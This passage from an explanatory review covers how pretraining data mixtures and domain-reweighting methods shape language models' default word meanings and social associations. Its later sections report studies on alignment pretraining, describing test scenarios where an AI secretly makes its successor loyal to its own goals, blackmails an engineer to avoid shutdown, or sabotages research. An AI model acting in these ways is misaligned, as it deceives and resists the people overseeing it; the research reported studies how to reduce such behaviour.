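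The results for removing sources from Dolma are just as hard to interpret. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores rose on one and fell on the other. Every removal raised the score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs, even the removal of computer code, which rarely describes how people look. This is likely because the model trained on the full mixture happened to score low, which would make every other model look worse by comparison.

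Quality filtering had the largest reported effect on an overall score. Keeping only the top 10% of pages raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one web corpus, a change that may be larger than chance would produce. The same step lowered the score by 1.9 points in DCLM-Baseline, so a developer can't assume that a filter that reduces stereotypes in one corpus will do so in another.

Overall scores may hide the effect of a source because they average over hundreds of associations, and a source could strengthen one while weakening another, as with "professor" and "nurse". Yahia and colleagues found a clearer pattern in individual sentence pairs. They counted how often the key words appeared together in samples of the pretraining text of two models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, with about a billion parameters each. The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its key words were more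 strongly associated in the text. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onward.

The correlation doesn't prove that the word pairs caused the preferences. A better experiment would be to choose words whose uses differ sharply between two sources, train several copies of a model on each of a few mixtures, and test each word separately. No experiment described here did this for the meaning of a word; the closest was the inconclusive comparison of small models for "may" and "must".

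## Domain reweighting: algorithms, gains and what they optimize

In those experiments, researchers chose the mixtures by hand, usually one source at a time or in round proportions. Developers of large models may have dozens of categories to balance, and many now use an algorithm to set the proportions. Domain reweighting changes how often each category appears in training without changing the documents. If the source mix shapes a model's defaults, these algorithms are already changing those defaults.

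### The problem

Suppose a corpus has *k* domains, which can be sources, topics or formats depending on the study. The developer picks weights α₁ to αₖ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Each training example then comes from domain *i* with probability α*ᵢ*, so the weights are roughly the token shares in the mixture formula. The goal is to

choose α to minimize L(θ(α))

where θ(α) is the model that results from training on that mixture and L is a target loss. The target could be the average surprisal of held-out text or of the correct answers to benchmark questions.

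The only sure way to find L for a given α is to train the model. Training a large model on hundreds of mixtures is too expensive, so most methods train small proxy models and assume that a mixture that works well for them will also work well for a large one.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method and applied it to the Pile, whose 22 domains are sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions and Ubuntu chat logs.

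They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture, then trained a proxy model of the same size, comparing the two as the proxy trained. A domain's excess loss is how much the proxy's loss on it exceeds the reference model's, with negative differences for individual tokens counted as zero. A high value means that the text is learnable, since the reference model learned it, but that the proxy hasn't yet. Unpredictable text gives both models a high loss, so its excess loss is low.

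After each step, the method multiplies a domain's weight by *e* raised to its excess loss and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With three domains and invented losses, one update looks like this:

| Domain | Weight before | Excess loss | Weight × *e*^(excess loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.550 | 42.6% |
| News | 33.3% | 0.2 | 0.407 | 31.6% |
| Forums | 33.3% | 0 | 0.333 | 25.8% |

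A second update with the same losses would raise the shops' share to 52%. In practice, the extra weight makes the proxy learn more from shop pages, which lowers their excess loss and slows the rise. The method also mixes a tiny uniform share into the weights at each step so that no domain disappears. The final weights are the average over all steps. The developer then discards the proxy and trains the large model on the new mixture.

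Xie and colleagues trained their main model, which had 8 billion parameters, on the Pile with the new domain weights. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the Pile's default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the new weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the main model.

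Reweighting raised the share of Pile-CC, the Pile's Common Crawl text, from 11% to 61%. It cut medical papers from PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5% and Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0%. Even so, the large model predicted held-out text better in all 22 domains, including those whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between also improves prediction in the rest.

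They also tried the method on a Google dataset with eight sources. Starting from equal weights, it assigned 2% to news, 4% to forums and 22% to conversations. Weights that Google had tuned directly on benchmarks were similar, with 2% each for news and forums and 27% for conversations. News therefore had little influence on how words were used in either mixture, although nobody had chosen to make a model's usage less like that of newspapers.

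### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the single proxy run with many cheaper ones. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each, on random mixtures of the 17 Pile sources that were still available. They then fitted a regression model to predict the loss from the weights. The simplest version is linear:

predicted loss = ω₀ + ω₁α₁ + … + ωₖαₖ

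A version built from decision trees, which can capture interactions between sources, was more accurate. Once fitted, it can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds. The researchers averaged the 100 best into a final mixture and trained a larger model on it.

The target was the loss on Pile-CC. To test the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.97, and the model trained on the predicted best mixture had a lower loss than all 64. RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation.

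Among the 64 models, the mixture affected some abilities more than others. Scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%, while scores on a test about social situations ranged only from 32.4% to 33.9%. Low loss on web text correlated with good benchmark scores more consistently than low loss on Wikipedia did, although developers have often given Wikipedia extra weight because of its reputation for quality.

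Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix to the topics and formats they had identified in Common Crawl. Their target was the loss on correct answers to two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. For each way of dividing the corpus, they trained 512 small models, then a model with a billion parameters on the predicted best mixture. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks:

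| Training data | Average accuracy (%) | Gain over the basic corpus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic corpus | 51.6 | – |
| Reweighted by format | 53.4 | 1.8 |
| Reweighted by topic | 53.7 | 2.1 |
| Reweighted by topic and format | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 2.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, reweighted by both | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 55.1 | 3.5 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter, reweighted by both | 56.1 | 4.5 |

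Reweighting by topic gave the largest average gain of any single way of dividing the data, but it lowered the score on HellaSwag, one of the two benchmarks it was optimized for, from 57.5% to 56.2%. When reweighting was combined with a filter, the mixture set the number of tokens from each category and the filter selected the best-scoring pages within each one.

The best mixture depended heavily on the benchmark. The best mixture for MMLU gave more weight to science and technology, history, health, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the one for HellaSwag gave more weight to home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. The word "model" probably refers to a scientific theory more often in a corpus tuned for MMLU, and to a fashion model more often in one tuned for HellaSwag. A developer who switches benchmarks could therefore change the default reading of "model"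 by accident, although the study didn't test word meanings.

### Mixing while the datasets change

RegMix and DoReMi assume a fixed list of domains, but developers keep adding, removing, splitting and cleaning datasets, and each change can make the old weights obsolete. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they dealt with this while developing Olmo 3, a later generation of the OLMo models.

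They first tested choices that earlier methods had made with little explanation. The number of small runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, and they settled on about three runs per domain. The size of the proxy models mattered more than RegMix had suggested. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as billion-parameter models did, with a correlation above 0.89. The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters.

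The difference from RegMix's 0.97 may come from what each study compared. RegMix compared very different sources, such as emails and mathematics problems, by their effect on the loss for web text. Chen and colleagues compared 24 topics within one web corpus by their effect on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense. That comparison is probably harder to make with a tiny model.

One way to handle a changing dataset is to reuse part of the old mixture, which leaves far fewer proportions to optimize. For example, if a team adds a collection of PDFs to a web corpus, the method keeps the web topics in their old proportions to one another and searches only for the right balance between the web as a whole and the PDFs.

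They tested this on a sequence of five changes that ended with 64 domains. Reusing mixtures improved performance on the 52 tasks by 11.6% compared with sampling each domain in proportion to its size. That was 95% of the gain from recomputing everything after each change, with 74% fewer small runs. Recomputing a few more weights achieved 98% of the gain, with 67% fewer runs.

Reusing old domain proportions works best when the new and old domains affect different benchmark tasks, but such domains can still share vocabulary. If the added PDFs were mostly patents, they might hardly affect the best proportions of the web topics while changing the corpus's overall associations for words like "said" and "embodiment". A team that wanted stable defaults would have to check them after each change to the domains.

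### Whether small runs predict large ones

Much of the evidence for these methods is that weights found with small proxy models improve larger models. DoReMi's weights improved on the default mixture at every proxy size that Xie and colleagues tried, from 70 million to a billion parameters. But beating the default mixture is easier than finding the best one. Proxies with 280 million parameters gave better weights than those with a billion, perhaps because the optimization method works less well for larger proxies.

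The best domain weights can also depend on the amount of training data. *AutoScale* (2024) optimized domain weights for GPT-2 Large at 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion training tokens. Each set helped more at the token count it was tuned for than at the other.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that the order of importance of some domains (sources from the Pile) reversed when they used ten times as much data (*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*). This violates RegMix's main assumption, that a mixture's rank stays the same as models and datasets grow. Curves fitted to the small runs also failed to predict the losses at the larger scale.

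The failure was worst in a test restricted to GitHub code and Enron emails. Weights chosen by people gave an average benchmark score of 37.7%, compared with 33.2% for RegMix, 35.5% for AutoScale and 38.2% for DoReMi. Yuan and colleagues' method scored 38.4%. It updates a probability distribution over the weights during training, which avoids the large swings they saw in DoReMi's weights.

They have an interest in showing that rival methods fail, and all their searches used a one-million-parameter proxy, the size that Chen and colleagues found unreliable. A larger proxy might have done better, but it wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of data scale, because its training run would still be short.

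*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes this to a difference in how often small and large runs repeat their data. Suppose a source contains 1 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the training mix. A test run of 1 billion tokens uses a tenth of the source once, but a full run of 100 billion tokens repeats the whole source ten times. The test run therefore measures the benefit of fresh text from that source, while the full run trains mostly on repeats.

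These problems would probably be more serious for defaults than for benchmark scores. A developer can find the mixture with the lowest loss if the small models rank the mixtures correctly, but setting a default reading at an even split requires the percentages to stay the same in the large model. If every large model described the animal 20 percentage points more often than its small counterpart, the ranking would be perfect, but a mixture that gave an even split in the small model would make the large one describe the animal 70% of the time.

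### What the objective leaves out

All of these methods minimize a loss on text or benchmark answers, and that loss barely changes when the default reading of a single word changes. Suppose "bat" appears once in 100,000 tokens and a new mixture makes each use one bit harder to predict. The average loss would rise by 0.00001 bits per token, far too little to affect the choice of domain weights.

Mixtures with nearly equal benchmark scores can also have very different sources. Yuan and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on the mixtures that three methods had chosen from the same 17 sources:

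| Method | Weight of Pile-CC (%) | Weight of Wikipedia (%) | Average benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 61 | 7 | 47.9 |
| RegMix | 87 | 2 | 48.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 59 | 31 | 48.5 |

The scores differ by about half a point, but the ratio of Wikipedia to crawled text is roughly 20 times as high in the last mixture as in RegMix's. Ali and colleagues found that small models trained on these two kinds of text described groups of people differently. The three models here could easily have different associations that their benchmark scores wouldn't show.

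This is also somewhat encouraging, because if many mixtures score about equally well, a developer could choose among them based on the defaults they produce, with little loss of ability. DoReMi found more than one good mixture. With a larger proxy model, it gave the most extra weight to OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, instead of Pile-CC. Models trained on either mixture did better than the baseline in all 22 domains.

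Xie and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could make models fairer by protecting groups that contribute little to the average loss, but they didn't measure this. The groups their algorithm protects are sources of text, such as Enron emails, and a model that does well on each source may still treat the people mentioned in it unfairly.

Methods that adjust weights during training have the same gap. *ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) first raises the weights of topics with a high loss, then lowers the weights of those whose loss stays high, on the theory that they contain noise. The paper tests this on a 124-million-parameter model with held-out text and standard benchmarks. One test adds shuffled characters, which are certainly noise, to a topic. But a topic full of dialect or slang might also keep a high loss, and lowering its weight would weaken the associations its writers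 have with everyday words.

#### Changing the loss instead of the data

*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps the mixture fixed and multiplies the loss on each domain by a coefficient, so that errors on some domains change the model more than errors on others. The domains are general knowledge, mathematics and code.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on seven tokens of knowledge text for every token of mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics loss raised its score on school mathematics problems from 27.7% to 38.6% and its MMLU score slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. An automatic version of the method made each domain's loss weight inversely proportional to the square root of that domain's current loss. After training on 240 billion tokens from three domains, a model using this version scored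 an average of 7.8 points higher across five benchmarks than a model trained on the same mixture without it.

For default associations, this means that the source mix no longer tells the whole story. If a developer multiplies the loss on register *r* by *m*ᵣ, the best prediction under the mixture formula weights that register by

*q*ᵣ = *t*ᵣ*f*ᵣ*m*ᵣ / Σₖ *t*ₖ*f*ₖ*m*ₖ

In the earlier invented example, shops supplied 5% of the tokens and "bat" meant the sports equipment in 74% of its uses. Doubling the loss on shop pages would have about the same effect as raising the 74% to 83%, without adding any pages. Auditors of the corpus would miss this change unless the developer published the coefficients.

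Li and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting losses may change the influence of biases in the data, and that they did not evaluate this. Their admission is useful because most papers on data mixing don't mention the issue.

### Reweighting aimed at associations

No published study seems to have used an algorithm to choose domain weights for pretraining a language model and then measured the model's word meanings or social associations. Yahia and colleagues came close by testing hand-picked mixtures, but nobody had optimized those mixtures for anything. In their combined training, Ali and colleagues gave Wikipedia far more weight than it would get in proportion to its size, but they left a fuller study of such mixtures to future work.

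Two related studies did target associations, but they reweighted individual examples instead of whole domains. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) studied datasets used to fine-tune models for specific tasks. In one of them, SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "Nobody" appeared in 2,368 training examples labeled as contradictions and only 13 with any other label, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appeared.

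Serrano and colleagues gave each example its own weight and searched for weights that would make thousands of words equally common under every label. This reduced the average imbalance in three of four datasets. It fell from 15.4 to 4.7 percentage points in QQP, a set of paired questions from Quora, but only from 5.7 to 4.0 in SNLI.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data and checked whether the model was still more accurate when a word came with its usual label. For SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias weakened but was still very strong. For the third dataset, it was weak to begin with and largely disappeared. Pretraining can't fully explain the remaining bias, because simpler models trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too. These tests measure the strength of the evidence for bias, so they don't show how much the bias shrank.

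One likely reason is that reweighting doesn't add variety. A model may memorize 13 examples with a large combined weight without learning how "nobody" works in other sentences. The reweighting also made pairs of neighboring words less balanced, so a model could relearn the old associations from phrases. In SNLI, the average imbalance of a sample of such pairs rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points.

The same thing could happen with default readings. A developer might balance the senses of "bat" by giving extra weight to a few wildlife pages, but make "cave" or "wing" more lopsided. Domain weights also give much coarser control. Serrano and colleagues could set about 549,000 separate weights for SNLI and still couldn't balance its words, whereas Wettig and colleagues had 24 topics to adjust.

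*CLIP the Bias* (2024) reports better results with captioned pictures. Its algorithm balances both how often each group appears in the data and how strongly group membership correlates with other attributes, which is an association in the sense used here. Balancing the data tended to make CLIP better at classifying pictures but sometimes made it worse at matching them with captions. With a better model design and quality filters, both improved. Accuracy on a standard classification test rose from 77% to 77.5%, and a measure of caption retrieval rose from 86% to 87%.

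The study is good evidence that data balancing can explicitly target an association without ruining a model's other abilities. It also found that fine-tuning on balanced data corrected imbalances in counts more effectively than imbalances in associations, which may therefore be harder to change. But the study concerns models that match pictures with text, and its results may not carry over to what a language model writes.

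### A possible association target

RegMix could include associations with little change, because its regression can predict any number that researchers can measure on the small models. What follows is a proposal, not an established method. Let *d*ⱼ(α) be how often a model trained on mixture α uses a particular default for word *j*, and let *g*ⱼ be the share the developer wants. The objective becomes:

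minimize L(θ(α)) + μ Σⱼ (*d*ⱼ(α) − *g*ⱼ)²

The number μ sets how much weight the developer gives to defaults relative to ability. Suppose a model trained on mixture A has a loss of 2.50 and interprets "bat" as the equipment 74% of the time, while one trained on mixture B has a loss of 2.52 and does so 55% of the time. If the target is 50%, the objective favors A when μ is below about 0.36 and B when it is higher.

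The procedure would have four steps:

1. Choose a few hundred words and the desired default for each.
2. Train small models on random mixtures, as in RegMix, and give each one the same bare prompts.
3. Fit one regression for the benchmark loss and others for the defaults.
4. Find the weights that minimize the combined objective, then train several larger models to check the result.

The second step would add little compute, since testing a small model takes much less than training it. But the models would have to be large and well trained enough to have learned the meanings in question, unlike several of the small models that Başar and colleagues trained. The developer would also have to justify the goals, since an even split isn't always the best default.

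Even with perfect measurements, the weights couldn't meet every goal. With 24 topics, only 23 weights can be set freely, since the last follows from the others, and under realistic conditions one mixture can't balance even the two words "may" and "must". The method could only reduce the average error across many words, which could increase the error for some of them.

### Scarce registers and coarse categories

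A desired mixture may also require more text from a domain than exists. If the domain has *N* tokens, a training run uses *R* tokens in total, and the developer allows at most *c* passes through any text, the domain's weight can't exceed *cN*/*R*. Reweighting alone can therefore do less for a scarce register as training runs get larger. The spoken register in the English HPLT text has about 32 billion tokens. With a limit of four passes, it could make up 12.8% of a run of 1 trillion tokens but less than 1% of a run of 15 trillion.

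Chen and colleagues built such a limit into their search and found that it changed the chosen mixture considerably. Wettig and colleagues avoided the problem by never giving a domain more than 6.5 times its natural share.

Reweighting changes how much text comes from each category but not how words are used within it, which is a problem when categories are too broad. British and American pages both appear under sports, health and politics, so topic weights have little effect on whether a model writes "color" or "colour". A developer who wanted to change that default would need categories based on region or spelling.

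Finer categories give more control. DoReMi helped more with the Pile's 22 sources than with the eight in Google's dataset, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the number of categories may be the reason. But finer categories also require more small training runs and leave less text in each. *LinMix* (2026) compares divisions into 24 topics, 288 combinations of topic and format, and 40 domains that add code and mathematics to the topics. Chen and colleagues' rule is about three small runs per domain, so 24 topics need 75 runs and 288 combinations need 867. The web text in *LinMix* averages less than 0.7 billion tokens per combination (195 billion in total), so a developer who raised the weight of a small combination would soon have to repeat its pages.

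Wettig and colleagues reduced the computation by optimizing topic and format weights separately and then multiplying them. If the best mixture has twice as much science and three times as many tutorials, science tutorials get six times their original weight. However, this method can't raise product pages about sport and lower product pages about clothes without also shifting other pages on those topics. Changing a model's default association for a single word might require that kind of adjustment.

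Developers still need to design categories even if they cluster pages automatically. When Wettig and colleagues used software to group pages by similarity, the groups followed topic much more closely than format, even with 576 groups. A developer who balanced such clusters would mostly be balancing topics, and could leave the proportions of shops, news and forums almost unchanged.

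## Experiments that add, rewrite or remove chosen documents

Reweighting changes the share of whole categories of documents, even when a developer wants to change only one default. The developer can instead leave the proportions alone and add, rewrite or remove only documents about the relevant subject. The most detailed experiment of this kind is about the term "AI".

### Adding documents about AI

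Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Developers tell a chatbot at the start of a conversation that it is an AI. If the model has learned from such texts how an AI typically behaves, it may also deceive people or resist being switched off.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more selective data in midtraining, the last phase before post-training. The first model got the ordinary text. For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, roughly 9% of the data, and other documents from the same corpus replaced them. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents,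 which made up about 1% of their tokens and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions that each offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order.

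Other language models wrote the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions, producing thousands for each question in the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries. They wrote none for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) | With matching documents, after post-training (%) |
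|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| AI documents removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs cut the score from 45% to 9%. Identical post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs narrowed the gap between these two models from 36 points to 22. The textbook questions show that the model had not just memorized answers, although those questions have the same format and cover similar dangers.

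The prompt says only "You are an artificial intelligence", so the score reflects a default association of "AI". The effect is surprisingly large. The blocklist flagged about 46 billion tokens, so 5 billion synthetic tokens would be only about a tenth of all the text about AI, and the simplest version of the mixture formula would predict a modest change. The effect is probably larger because the synthetic documents resemble the prompts much more closely than ordinary pages about AI do. Nearly all of them describe a system deciding whether to deceive someone, which few ordinary pages do.

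Timing also mattered. Adding half a billion tokens of good examples in a short extra stage at the end of training lowered the score to 0.9%, which was below the score from spreading ten times as much text over the whole of training. After post-training, the two approaches had similar scores, at 15% and 13%.

The 45% is weak evidence of a bad default. Guessing would give 50%, and the ordinary model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position in the list, which pulls the average toward 50% when the order is reversed half the time. The model may have had no strong expectation about AIs. But bad examples can create such an expectation, since adding them only at the end raised the score to 73%.

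For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which went through more extensive post-training, scored 15% on the same questions without this intervention. Good post-training may therefore achieve much of what the documents did.

Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples lowered some ability scores. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. Scores fell from 85% to 74% in school science and from 66% to 55% in physical common sense. Combining the good examples with the filtered corpus kept both scores at their old level but lowered school mathematics from 35% to 24%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each model was trained only once, at a cost of about $35,000.

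### Attempts to repeat and extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, without any safety training that could hide differences between the copies.

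The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, with smaller gaps. The models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly on five of seven tests of chat behavior. On a sixth, which measures concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

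Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may matter more than how the AI in that text behaves. The amount of added text may also have been too small. The documents seem to have changed the model's answers mainly when a question resembled them, which is a much narrower change than a new default association with "AI" across all questions.

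Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a scenario in which an AI agent learns it is about to be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail an engineer. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how its model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used its new methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

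One side experiment fits the idea of a default for "AI" particularly well. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently changed the model's associations with its own name more than its associations with AIs in general.

Fiction worked less well for Tice and colleagues. Classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than their documents about specific dilemmas. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, whereas Anthropic's stories focus on why the character acts as it does. The models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison doesn't show what makes a story effective.

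Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can very easily undo the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%.

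Both versions of the model could still describe the charter, and endorsed it about equally often. A test of only the model's associations with good dispatching would have missed the change. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a more positive result. They gave two models identical fine-tuning and found that the models could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. The two findings are compatible, because added documents can settle what later training leaves open but may have little effect where that training pushes even slightly the other way.

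#### From AI to its users

*Social Priors* (2026) is about people and has the tightest control over its documents of these experiments. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson had a language model write each document in four versions that shared a task, setting and genre and differed only in the main motive of the AI's users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the job done. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 12,000 documents of each kind.

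The copies trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Judgments about users shifted even when these documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. Documents about misaligned AI didn't have the same effect, so the change depended on whom the text described.

But the effect also spread beyond the documents' subject, AI users. The same copies gave answers that showed less trust in people in general and rated the world as less safe and less good. Changing one variable in the text can therefore change more than one association in the model. This training came after all the other training, as in Feng and colleagues' work with partisan news, and that timing may exaggerate the effect.

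### Rewriting existing documents

Rewriting changes text already in the corpus. In the early 2020s, researchers mostly used it to reduce stereotypes, using word lists to swap "he" for "she" or one name for another. This method causes mistakes because changing one word often requires changes elsewhere in the passage.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected 98,583 passages that people had rewritten to change someone's gender, ethnicity or age, and used them to train a program to do the same. The program takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a new attribute, then adjusts every reference to that person. It leaves words like "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged because the purpose is to weaken their links to a gender.

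A language model pretrained on rewritten text was generally less biased than models trained on the original text, and did as well on other language tasks. Rewriting the fine-tuning data also reduced bias on average.

The method introduces factual errors. In one example from Qian and colleagues, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, who complains about living with his mother. They accept false history in a research setting, but such errors matter more in a model that people consult for facts.

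The share of passages to rewrite also matters. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a corpus are women. Swapping men and women in every passage would make 80% of the nurses men, and an even split requires swapping half. A developer therefore has to choose a target proportion and estimate the current one at least roughly.

For spelling, rewriting existing text looks much easier than finding more British text. A program could use Nayeem and Rafiei's list of spelling pairs to change "color" to "colour" in any chosen fraction of a corpus, though it would need to skip names like Pearl Harbor. None of the experiments described here tried this.

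"Bat" is harder because both meanings use the same word. A program could replace "bat" with "baseball bat" on shop pages, but that would remove sporting uses of "bat" on its own and might strengthen the animal meaning as the default.

#### Commenting on harmful pages

A newer approach adds a comment to documents without changing their original words. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to score web documents for harmful content. They then added a short first-person reflection to every harmful document and to a sample of harmless documents with the same total number of tokens. Each reflection judges the text by a written set of values. The reflections average 53 tokens and appear in about 10% of documents, but they add only 0.55% to the training text.

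The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One comparison model was trained on the ordinary documents, and another learned nothing from the harmful ones. After the same post-training, the models trained with reflections resisted attempts to extract dangerous answers better than either comparison model.

Their results on timing partly contradict Tice and colleagues. Adding reflections only in midtraining was enough to make a model resist such attempts. But only models trained on reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice first in unfamiliar moral dilemmas and chose the risky action less often. On risky choices, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. The two studies used different documents, tests and post-training, so it is still unclear when a developer should intervene.

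### Removing unwanted text

Removal seems the simplest option. If a model shouldn't produce insults, it makes sense not to train it on them, and many developers filter toxic pages out of their corpora. (Quality filters also remove some kinds of page, but usually as a side effect.)

Removing the texts behind an unwanted default doesn't replace it with a better one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out most text about AI lowered misalignment much less than adding good examples did. The filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy in a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers moved closer to guesses.

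Toxic text can also be useful later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts some of a model's internal values away from the direction that corresponds to toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests:

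| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was at first more toxic than the one trained without it, but was less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on few examples of toxicity, its representation of the concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so a correction can't target toxicity without affecting them too. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal values of a model trained with 4chan text.

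The benefit was greatest at about 10% 4chan data and shrank above that. Strong steering, which produced the 2.6 figure, also damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the right percentage for a commercial model could be very different.

Seeing bad behavior in pretraining might make a model easier to corrupt as well as easier to correct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a toy experiment with artificial data in which a model was taught bad behavior on one narrow task after pretraining, and the behavior spread to other tasks. For the tasks that were harder to learn, this spread seemed to depend on the model having seen the bad variant in pretraining.

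The case for keeping some exposure is stronger for word meanings. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity. Likewise, a Chinese model trained with no adult pages might always take "old driver" to mean an experienced driver. That could be the right default, but the model would also be more likely to miss the slang meaning when it was intended.

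*Position* (2026) argues that alignment research is unintentionally equipping censors, and points out that data filters can suppress any kind of information. Someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can also influence the models of other developers who use it without knowing it was changed.

### Compared with balancing sources

| Method | What it acts on | What the developer must know first | Main cost | Side effects |
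|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing sources | Every word in each source | The source of each page and how each source uses the word | Many small training runs | Changes to other words |
| Adding | One subject | The desired default and where it should apply | Writing the documents | Spread to related beliefs, possible loss of ability |
| Rewriting | Chosen words or pages | Which forms are interchangeable, and in what proportion | Processing the corpus | False statements |
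| Removing | One subject or kind of text | How to recognize unwanted text | Checking every page, and lost text | Weaker recognition, sometimes harder correction |

Adding documents is the easiest of the three to try on an existing model. Tice and colleagues got their lowest score with a late training stage that used a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the model's training, and half of those tokens were repeats of earlier data. A developer can test several sets of documents this way without retraining the model from scratch. Removal and most kinds of rewriting have to happen before the model is trained on the text.

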